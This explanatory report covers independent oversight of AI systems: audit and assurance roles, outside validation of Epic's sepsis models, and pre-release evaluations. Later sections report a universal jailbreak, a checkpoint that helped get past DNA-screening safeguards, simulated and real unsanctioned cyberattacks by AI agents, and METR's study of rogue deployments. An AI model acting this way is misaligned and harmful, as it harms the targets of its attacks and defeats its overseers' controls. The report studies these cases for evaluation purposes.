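# Independent third-party oversight of AI systems before release and in operation

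## What is independent oversight of an AI system, and who does it?

Independent oversight of an AI system means that someone other than the company behind the system checks it before release, while people use it, or both. The overseer may be a government laboratory, a non-profit, an accounting firm, a software vendor or an academic with an ordinary user account. Software that does the checking also counts as an overseer. The vocabulary is inconsistent because it comes from accounting, product certification and machine learning, which use words such as "audit" differently.

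A hypothetical bank offers its customers an AI service agent that handles 100,000 conversations a day, looks up accounts and issues refunds. The bank pays another company for access to the underlying AI model rather than training its own. The bank's engineers wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the account database and the refund tool, and added a filter on what customers see.

The bank pays for a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. A model cannot issue a refund on its own. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, into an application that people can use. An agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Without the tools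 to look up accounts and issue refunds, the bank's system would be a chatbot.

The company that trained the model is the developer, a term that also covers a company that builds a whole AI system and sells it to others. The bank is the deployer because it puts the AI to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, also counts as developers firms that add significant new features, such as tool use, to an existing model. A bank that built enough around its model could therefore be both developer and deployer.

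Brundage and his co-authors use "frontier" only for general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best. The bank's model could well come from a frontier developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents in use, found that nearly all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

A model and the system built on it need separate checks. A laboratory can test the model for months without learning anything about the bank's refund tool, which did not exist at the time. Only four of the 30 agents in the Index came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model.

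### Evaluation, audit, assurance and monitoring

An evaluation, in Brundage and colleagues' broad sense, is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, someone might write 2,000 fictional conversations, including a few hundred with customers who claim refunds the bank does not owe, and count how often the agent pays out. The result might be 12 wrong refunds in 2,000 conversations. Whether that is tolerable is a separate question, and the people who ran the test need not have a view on it.

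An audit compares the system with requirements that somebody has already set. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, the auditor needs those requirements first to know what information to collect. For the bank's agent, one requirement might be "no refund without a matching charge on the account". The auditor goes through test results and refund records and reports how closely the agent followed it.

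Some audits examine the bank's management and not the agent itself. They check whether the bank has a process for assessing AI risks and keeps the documents it should. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, is one such audit. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that an organisation with excellent paperwork can still deploy a hiring model with biased results. Likewise, the bank could hold the certificate while its agent refunded the wrong people.

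Assurance is the justified confidence that all this gives people who rely on the system. Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, places it a layer above testing: an independent professional weighs the test evidence and issues an opinion that others can rely on. Accountants have a formal standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which sets out two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion directly, such as that the agent followed the refund rules. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether they found anything to suggest that the bank's account of its agent was materially wrong. A hurried reader could easily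 mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

Sources disagree on how an audit differs from assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audits as narrower. In their account, which credits the distinction to business accounting, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to help them improve it. In the IAASB framework, however, an audit is one type of assurance engagement, and its subject can be a process, such as a company's internal controls. The IAASB's usage seems safer to adopt, if only because, as Brown recounts, the European Commission drew on the IAASB's ISAE 3000 standard when it wrote the audit method for large online platforms.

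Run-time monitoring means watching what a system does while customers use it, either live or from its records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system in at least partial operation, including field studies. One reason to monitor a system in use is that tests can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not show up in a test of 2,000, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100,000 conversations daily.

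A monitor is software that watches an AI system, and it is often an AI model too. An oversight platform is a product that combines a monitor with testing, record-keeping and the ability to block actions, which a vendor sells separately from the AI it oversees. The consultancy Gartner calls an AI-based tool that supervises other AI agents a "guardian agent".

### Independent of whom?

People who certify products classify checks by who carries them out. In ISO/IEC's terms, the provider carries out a first-party check, as when a developer tests its own model. Someone with a user's interest in the product, typically the buyer, carries out a second-party check, as when a bank tries out a model before signing the contract. A third-party checker must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product, so a laboratory with no stake in the purchase can do this kind of check.

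The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that a company doing first-party checks has the best access to the relevant material, and that outsiders will often start from its self-assessment. It also warned that companies may judge themselves too leniently.

These labels depend on what is being checked. The developer provides the model and the bank buys it, so bank employees who check the model are doing a second-party check. But the bank provides the customer-service agent to its customers, so the same employees would be doing a first-party check if they checked the agent.

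If a bank deploys a developer's model and buys an oversight platform from another company, most people would call the platform vendor a third party, and in the loose sense it is, because it is neither developer nor deployer. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, so a vendor can be independent of one party but not another. The platform vendor is independent of the model's developer unless its monitor runs on that developer's model, which is quite possible in a market with three dominant model families. In the usual arrangement, it is not independent of the bank, because the bank sets the alarm thresholds, decides who reads the alerts and can switch the platform off.

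Under ISO/IEC's notes, which cover almost exactly this situation, an outside body's work still counts as first-party if the body acts for the provider and under the provider's control, as when a consultant carries out a company's internal audit. The work counts as second-party if the body acts for the buyer and under the buyer's control. A month with no problems on the platform's dashboard is thus decent evidence about the developer's model, but it is only a little better than the bank's own word as evidence that the bank is running its agent properly.

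The bank would pay an audit firm as well as the platform vendor, but the two differ in who decides what to examine. Under the IAASB framework, the auditor determines the nature, timing and extent of the procedures. If the client's terms restrict the work so much that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion, the auditor must refuse to take it on as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it. Independence also depends on money, access and freedom to publish.

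Kim and colleagues use a looser test. They count an assessment as third-party if the people doing it are external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include an assessment by the bank's own internal audit department.

### The overseers and whom they serve

METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. Groups like it test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release and by agreement with the developer. They aim to serve the public, but Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and evaluators as dependent on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Several of the co-authors work at METR or Apollo Research, another evaluator, so they have first-hand knowledge of the problem but also an interest in more auditing.

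The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government institutes, do similar testing. Their tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Each institute answers to its own government, so neither would be working for the invented bank if it were in Frankfurt. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Keller, Steed and Bergman write that "American companies and consumers rely on" NIST's measurements when they develop and adopt AI, so the companies that CAISI tests are among those it exists to help.

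Audit firms have a paying client and, in principle, a duty to whoever reads the report. They range from the Big Four accountancies to specialists such as BABL AI. In the UK, the British Standards Institution sells an algorithm-auditing service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance sector, which together added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this sector. AI assurance is not yet a profession with agreed qualifications. According to techUK's *One year on*, a consortium under BCS, the British computing institute, has been trying to make it one.

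Commercial platform vendors serve the deployers who buy from them. Rao and colleagues, writing for CAISI, found that the market for monitoring tools was growing quickly and included both open-source and proprietary tools.

Regulators act for the public, within the powers the law gives them, and are hard to place in the three-party scheme. ISO/IEC lists them among organisations that represent users' interests, which makes a regulator's own inspection second-party. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* puts government in a separate, fourth category. A regulator can also require a company to hire someone to do the checking instead of doing it itself.

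Outside researchers, mostly academics and security specialists, also oversee AI systems. They choose what to test, and their work serves anyone who reads the results. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier AI had no more access than an ordinary user. A researcher studying the bank could open an account and try to talk the agent into a refund, but could not see the bank's records of the other 99,999 conversations that day.

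### The five roles in ISAE 3000

Accountants' assurance standard, ISAE 3000, is more precise than the phrase "third party" because it separates five roles by the job each does. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined. The measurer, or evaluator, measures it against the criteria. The engaging party agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner. The practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion. The intended users use that conclusion to make decisions.

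One organisation can hold several of these roles, but the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party can be an intended user, but not the only one. The table applies the roles to three kinds of oversight from the bank example. Only the audit would be a formal engagement under the standard; the other two columns are analogies.

| Role | Audit of the bank's agent | Outside test of the model before release | The bank's oversight platform |
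|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The bank | The developer | The bank |
| Measurer | The bank's testers, or a technical firm | The outside evaluator | The bank or the vendor, using the monitor |
| Engaging party | The bank, or a regulator | Usually the developer | The bank |
| Practitioner | The audit firm | The outside evaluator | Nobody |
| Intended users | The bank's board, its regulator, its customers | The public, governments, buyers such as the bank | The bank's own staff |

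In the platform column, no independent person draws a conclusion for anyone outside the bank, even though the monitor may read all 100,000 conversations, far more than any auditor would. An audit firm could supply that conclusion, using the platform's records as evidence.

In the audit column, the bank takes the measurements and the audit firm checks them. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement. When the outside assessor also takes the measurements, as in the test of the model, it is a direct engagement. AI evaluators have tried both, though without the accountants' rules on ethics and quality control. Most of their work resembles direct engagements. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is closer to attestation, and Brundage and colleagues consider it one of the first real audits in the field.

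Government institutes don't fit neatly into these roles. If the UK AI Security Institute tests a model so that British ministers can decide what to do about it, the practitioner and an important intended user are both part of the British state. The test can still be sound, but a foreign reader has less reason to rely on it. Outside researchers usually have no engaging party. Because nobody has agreed terms with them, the bank cannot narrow their scope, but it also has no obligation to show them anything.

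ISAE 3000 is a general standard, and a subject it covers can later get its own. Sustainability reporting will move to a separate standard for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). For AI, Brown thinks the general standard already settles who should do what, but that there are too few criteria. The auditor of the bank's agent would soon face this shortage. "No refund without a matching charge" is easy to check, but the bank will also want to say that its agent treats customers fairly, and someone must decide what to measure before an auditor can check that.

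## Why do organisations look beyond the developer's own checks?

The bank's cheapest option is to trust the developer, and there is a decent case for doing so. The developer has already tested the model, so the bank could read the results, try a few conversations and open the service to customers.

A developer's staff know the model better than anyone. They remember what went wrong in earlier versions and can repeat a test overnight with different settings. They can also fix the problems they find, whereas an outside evaluator who discovers that the model invents account balances can only report it to the developer and wait. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing, accept that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security.

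Outside checks also cost money, and a check before release may delay a finished product. The evaluators may need to see training methods that would help competitors, or weaknesses that criminals could exploit. Brundage and colleagues concede that much of this information is legitimately confidential, and they suggest workarounds, such as letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But they also say that nobody can yet carry out the two most demanding of their four levels of audit, and that only the highest level would rule out serious deception by the developer.

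Bad outside checks can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed outside assessment system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. A bank whose AI system has been certified may also stop looking for problems.

### One developer's figures under test

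Organisations may distrust a developer's own tests because the developer makes money when the product goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues describe companies as "checking their own homework" and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries. The developer can answer that it also loses money on a faulty product, because customers leave and some sue. Both arguments are plausible, so it helps to look at a developer whose numbers outsiders have checked repeatedly.

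Epic Systems sells patient-record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that is present in about one in three patients who die in hospital. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

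In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published a test of the model on their own hospital's records, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, and compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis close to the one US health agencies use. The AUC was 0.63.

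Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 181 stays, but only 22 of those involved sepsis. It raised no alert for the other 44 sepsis cases. Doctors had often acted already. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients in the study, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Singh and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, though Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors are already worried, so Singh's team discarded scores that came after a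 clinician had intervened.

The case is weaker evidence of greed than it first appears, because a developer with nothing to sell could have chosen the same definitions. But a hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" on an information sheet would have had trouble seeing how much those figures depended on the definitions.

Other researchers have since checked more of Epic's tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of more than 2.3 million patients in total. In 2022, Epic replaced the sepsis model with a second version that dealt with the earlier criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how that version performed across 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four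 US health systems. The table compares Epic's figures with the outside ones. The last row comes from Wong and colleagues and the others from Patel and colleagues.

| What the Epic model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
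| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

Epic's figure is higher in every row except the last, though the gap for deterioration is trivial. Epic could have produced this pattern by overstating its models' performance, or by honestly testing each model at hospitals much like those that supplied its training data. Epic does train its models on data from a small number of hospitals. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a figure hardly needs to know. Either way, some of Epic's claims held up and others did not, and a hospital could not have told which from Epic's documentation alone.

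The case also partly supports the developer. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems, and only Epic could have built it. The outside checks were slow. The Michigan result came three years after version 1, and the study of version 2 took 16 authors and appeared about four years after the release. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 and so did not benefit from the improvements.

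The hospitals that tested the sepsis models on their own patients were not strictly third parties in the ISO/IEC sense, because they were all Epic's customers. That is also why they had the patient records. Their work was valuable to everyone else because they published it.

### What developers leave unpublished

Epic gave a figure for version 1, but for version 2, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's results. An ordinary customer might never have learned those results.

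Buyers of AI agents often have even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reviewed published safety information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 25 of them, it found no results from the developer's own safety tests. It found nothing about third-party testing for 23, and documented third-party testing for only three (Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex); the other four fall into neither group. Nine of the 30 had published scores on tests of ability, so some developers were more willing to publish what their agents could do than how safely they did it.

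These numbers measure only disclosure. The researchers used public information and correspondence with the companies, and they marked a field "none found" when they found nothing, which does not confirm that no test took place. The summary on the project's website, the AI Agent Index, drops this distinction and lists 23 agents as having "no third-party testing", a stronger claim than the research supports. However, the companies had four weeks to correct the entries before publication, so any company with a good outside report had an easy opportunity to mention it. Only four provided substantive comments.

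Some developers disclose that a test took place but not how it went, which is hardly more useful to a buyer than saying nothing. HubSpot, which makes business software, has said that a firm called PacketLabs ran a standard security exercise in which it tried to break into HubSpot's Breeze agents. The Index's researchers could find neither the method nor the results.

Brundage and colleagues don't think it is enough for developers to publish more, though that is the best alternative to outside checks. The biggest developers already do so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index with information in all eight safety categories, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also reported more than most. If the bank builds on a model from one of these companies, it will have plenty to read. But readers of a public report usually can't tell the exact conditions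 under which the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing details ought to stay secret, and for those the only options are to take the developer's word or to let a trusted outsider look.

### The deployer's own use

Even if the developer is honest and publishes everything, its tests cover the model as the developer used it, and a bank will use it differently.

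The four health systems in the study of Epic's second sepsis model all ran the same product, each tuned to its own past patients, but its performance varied between them. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients. At each system's 60% setting, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Wong and colleagues think this is partly because the big specialist hospitals treat more complicated patients, whose sepsis tends to start later and is harder to predict.

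The speed of a hospital's laboratory also made a difference. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell within that period, against about 10% at Emory. Epic could not have discovered Michigan's rate by testing at its own headquarters.

The gap should be wider for AI agents, which can do more than produce a score. The developer has never seen the bank's refund tool or its instructions to the agent. The Index describes the same split at HubSpot, which cannot foresee every use of the agents its customers build from its templates, while those customers cannot inspect the underlying model. The Index warns that buyers and regulators who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured.

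All this is a strong reason to look beyond the developer's checks, but a much weaker reason to hire an outsider. The bank knows its refund rules better than any audit firm and could run its own tests of the agent, as the hospitals did. But many deployers don't run their own tests. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without checking them on their own patients. A small clinic, unlike a large bank, probably lacks the staff for such a test and may need to borrow someone else's.

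### Agents from several vendors

The bank may soon buy a second vendor's agent to handle staff IT requests and a third vendor's agent to write software. Each vendor can supply controls for its own product, but if the customer-service agent hands a job to the IT agent, neither vendor necessarily sees the whole transaction, and the bank has two sets of records in two formats.

Gartner, the consultancy behind the term "guardian agent", bases much of its argument for separate oversight on this problem. In a 2026 article in The Hacker News about Gartner's market guide, the vendor Orchid Security says Gartner expects companies to need an independent layer of guardian agents that works across cloud providers and platforms. Orchid itself argues that a cloud provider can supervise the agents on its own system, but can no longer see what they do once they call outside tools or pass tasks to another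 provider.

Companies seem to mix suppliers. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let the customer choose between models from different developers. A bank using one of these could replace its agent's model with another developer's, and the first developer's test results would no longer apply.

However, a separate layer also has blind spots. Orchid, which has an interest in promoting the idea, admits that a central checkpoint works only if the agents' traffic passes through it, and that teams may bypass it. Platforms also lack common interfaces through which an outside tool could supervise them. A company that buys everything from one vendor would gain less from a separate layer and might reasonably start with the vendor's built-in controls. The argument from having many vendors mostly doesn't apply to such a company, but its vendor still has an interest in its own good results.

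### Insurers, buyers and regulators

Sometimes the deployer accepts the developer's word but someone else, most clearly a regulator, does not. US federal health agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, whichever company's software raises the alarm. If the alarm fails, the hospital has to explain its figures, so it has a reason to want evidence beyond the developer's information sheet. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at Gartner, says in the firm's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that regulators now expect documentation ready for an audit. Legal requirements vary a good deal by country and sector.

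Business customers have some power here too. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 25 had a documented compliance standard, but only three had documented third-party safety testing. The usual standards include SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The most likely explanation for the gap is that vendors supply what corporate buyers ask for, and these buyers routinely ask for security paperwork but seldom ask how an agent behaves. If so, buyers could get behavioural tests as well if enough of them insisted.

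The evidence on insurers is thinner. Brundage and colleagues list them, along with investors, among the people who need a reliable way to verify developers' promises. They also urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An exclusion lets an insurer refuse claims arising from a particular cause, so a company that wanted its cover back might have to provide an outside audit. This is plausible, but it is a proposal from people who want more audits, and two of the co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insuring AI. It does not establish that insurers already require outside checks.

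An organisation that needs a document to satisfy a third party may not care much what is in it. If a bank's insurer accepts any certificate, for example, the bank has an incentive to buy the cheapest. Outside demand therefore produces useful checks only when the people asking for them know enough to reject a bad one.

### Are separate oversight platforms spreading?

Vendors say that companies are rushing to buy separate oversight tools. They usually cite Gartner's forecasts, which deserve some caution because Gartner sells advice both to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it.

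In February 2026 Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports that Gartner put spending on them at less than 1% of what businesses spend on AI agents, and expected the share to reach 5–7% by 2028. Gartner also predicted that by 2029 guardian agents would let more than 70% of companies do without about half of the security systems that now protect their agents' activities. Astrix Security, a vendor, reports that this last forecast applies specifically to "independent" guardian agents.

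Those are predictions, but Gartner described current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots". Gartner (2025) had earlier forecast that guardian agents would take at least 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. The two forecasts are hard to compare because the earlier one is a share of the market, the newer one is a share of companies' budgets, and they cover different years.

Estimates of spending on AI governance all show growth, but they differ, possibly because they cover different things. In February 2026 Gartner expected organisations to spend $492 million on AI governance that year. In August, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million for the same year, rising to $462 million in 2027. On the August numbers, governance platforms make up about a tenth of a $2.8 billion market for securing AI, and spending on them in 2025 would have been roughly $155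 million, a small enough base to make such fast growth plausible.

Spending is also a poor measure of independence. Gartner expects the big established vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms, partly by adding AI features to their existing products. Large security companies are also buying the specialist start-ups. If the bank's cloud provider acquires the bank's oversight platform, the spending still counts towards market growth, but the bank no longer has oversight from a separate company.

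It is unclear how many companies run agents that need oversight. Astrix cites Gartner's guide as reporting that 17% of chief information officers had deployed agents, while a 2025 survey by the venture firm Team8, quoted by Orchid, found agents in use at nearly 70% of enterprises. Orchid describes an agent in that survey as any system that can answer and act, which is a loose definition. Because these estimates differ so much, percentages for the use of tools that monitor agents deserve little weight.

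In a 2025 Gartner survey of 360 organisations, those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at governing AI as those without. This correlation is unsurprising, because an organisation that takes AI risk seriously will probably write good policies and hire capable people as well as buy a platform. The survey doesn't show how much the platform contributed.

Less evidence comes from sources with nothing to sell, and more of it concerns supply than use. Rao and colleagues described a growing market, and the UK government counted assurance companies. Both show that many firms offer such services, but not how many banks or hospitals use them. The Index helps explain why a deployer might want a separate tool. Twelve of its 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. A bank running one of those agents would need another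 way to find out what it had done.

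## What can an outside evaluator establish before release?

An outside evaluator who has a few weeks to test a copy of an unreleased model can often show that the model can do something dangerous or that one of its safeguards fails. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on how often failures are likely to occur, and that limit applies only if real use resembles the test.

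### An engagement from start to finish

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in 2026. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It received revised versions of the model on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

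The evaluator and the developer first agree on which risks the evaluator will examine and what it may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that they usually do this in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. When SecureBio examined the misuse of biology, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

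The developer then hands over a version of the model. OpenAI gave more access than most evaluators get, supplying several variants of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) with different safeguards. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can add classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Some variants had both protections, as the public version would. Another had its biology classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" variant had neither protection.

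Next the evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, gets poor instructions or lacks a tool, so an evaluator who takes the score at face value will underestimate what a determined user could achieve. SecureBio therefore left refused questions out of its knowledge scores, so those scores measure what the model knows, not how much help a member of the public would get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise switched off the safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which models tried to break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI warned that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

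The evaluator measures the dangerous capabilities of the unrestricted model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, the variant without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about three percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio also asked the model to carry out long tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, and had virologists question it by hand. It concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from its predecessors.

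The important finding was that the new OpenAI checkpoint refused only 2.1% of requests on a safeguard test where earlier checkpoints had refused every request even with the classifiers off. The test, from SecureBio, measures whether an AI agent can get around the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. In some cases the new checkpoint replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although a user could have applied the same help to the original.

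SecureBio reported the flaw to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused 100% of the requests. In the variants with full safeguards, classifiers had blocked the requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the flaw. It still mattered because someone could trick the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for customers it trusts.

These results are strong evidence that the model had a flaw, but somewhat weaker evidence that the fix worked, because OpenAI knew which test its model had failed and SecureBio used the same test to check the fix. A model that had learned to refuse this kind of request in general would score 100%, but so might a model that had learned to refuse only requests worded like the ones in the test.

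SecureBio published its summary and a full technical report on 2 December, 15 days after the release. But Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, often omit an outside evaluator's methods and sometimes its name.

The developer decides what to do with the findings. It can repair the model, as OpenAI did here, or restrict who may use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the US government what the model could do and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of trusted partners.

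### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked. Evaluators also want to know its tendencies, such as whether it lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. These are harder to test because the evaluator has to create a situation that encourages the behavior without telling the model to do it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of the model before its release. Several AI systems had attacked real targets after their operators had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity test, most prominently in the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way. It used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so no real computer was at risk, and it turned off the classifiers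 that would normally block an attack. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

The comparison between models is more useful than the rates. A simulation that provokes attacks unusually often should do so for all three models, so their ranking should stay roughly the same, but nobody can convert the rate in a simulation into a rate in ordinary use. Evaluators disagree on how much to trust such tests. In its largest assessment, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and standard tests of tendencies, and drew instead on incidents during real work and on cheating by models in its own tests.

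### Checking the developer's work or starting afresh

The evaluator can also examine the developer's own evidence. *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. "Confirmation" checks the developer's assessment, "robustness" tests the same safety claims by different methods, and "supplementation" lends the developer expertise or staff. The table lists the main methods with the weaknesses that the Forum itself acknowledges.

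| Function | Method | What the assessor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | Needs details that may be secret, and results vary between runs |
| Confirmation | Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the right thing | Misses mistakes in how the developer ran them |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion | Relies on documents, which describe the intended design |
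| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Chooses and runs new tests | Quality varies between assessors |
| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Attacks the safeguards as a criminal might | Depends on the tester's skill, and real attackers may later find something worse |
| Supplementation | Specialist help | Designs tests for the developer's internal use | Depends on smooth cooperation with the developer's staff |

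Confirmation lets the assessor start from everything the developer already knows. In a holistic review, for example, the assessor may notice that the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and, in 2026, Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research.

An assessor who works within the developer's framework may inherit its mistakes. Someone who reran Epic's own test of its first sepsis model would probably have got the same figure as Epic, and missed what the Michigan team found by using different patients and a different definition of sepsis. An evaluator with time for only one approach would usually learn more from an independent test, although a replication is better at catching simple errors in the developer's numbers.

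Supplementing a developer's work is useful, but a specialist who works under the developer's control is doing a first-party check. The Frontier Model Forum also stretches the idea of an outside assessment by allowing company employees to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check. A reader who sees "third-party assessment" in a system card should therefore find out who chose the tests.

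### A jailbreak in six hours

An outside evaluation can find a serious flaw and still leave doubt about whether it was fixed, as a government institute's test of GPT-5.5 shows. Experts at the institute, AISI, attacked the model's safeguards and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the jailbreak would have given anyone who knew it access to the model's hacking abilities.

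OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with external testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify that version.

OpenAI's account may well be right, since it had a specific flaw to repair and good reason to repair it. But for the version released to the public, readers have only OpenAI's word and the results of testers it organised. With GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, SecureBio received the revised model 11 days before release and could repeat its test. An agreement that guarantees a retest of the final version would make later claims of a fix much easier to believe.

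### METR's assessment of four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models.

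METR divided the problem into what the agents could do, what they might attempt and whether the safeguards would stop them. It measured ability with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

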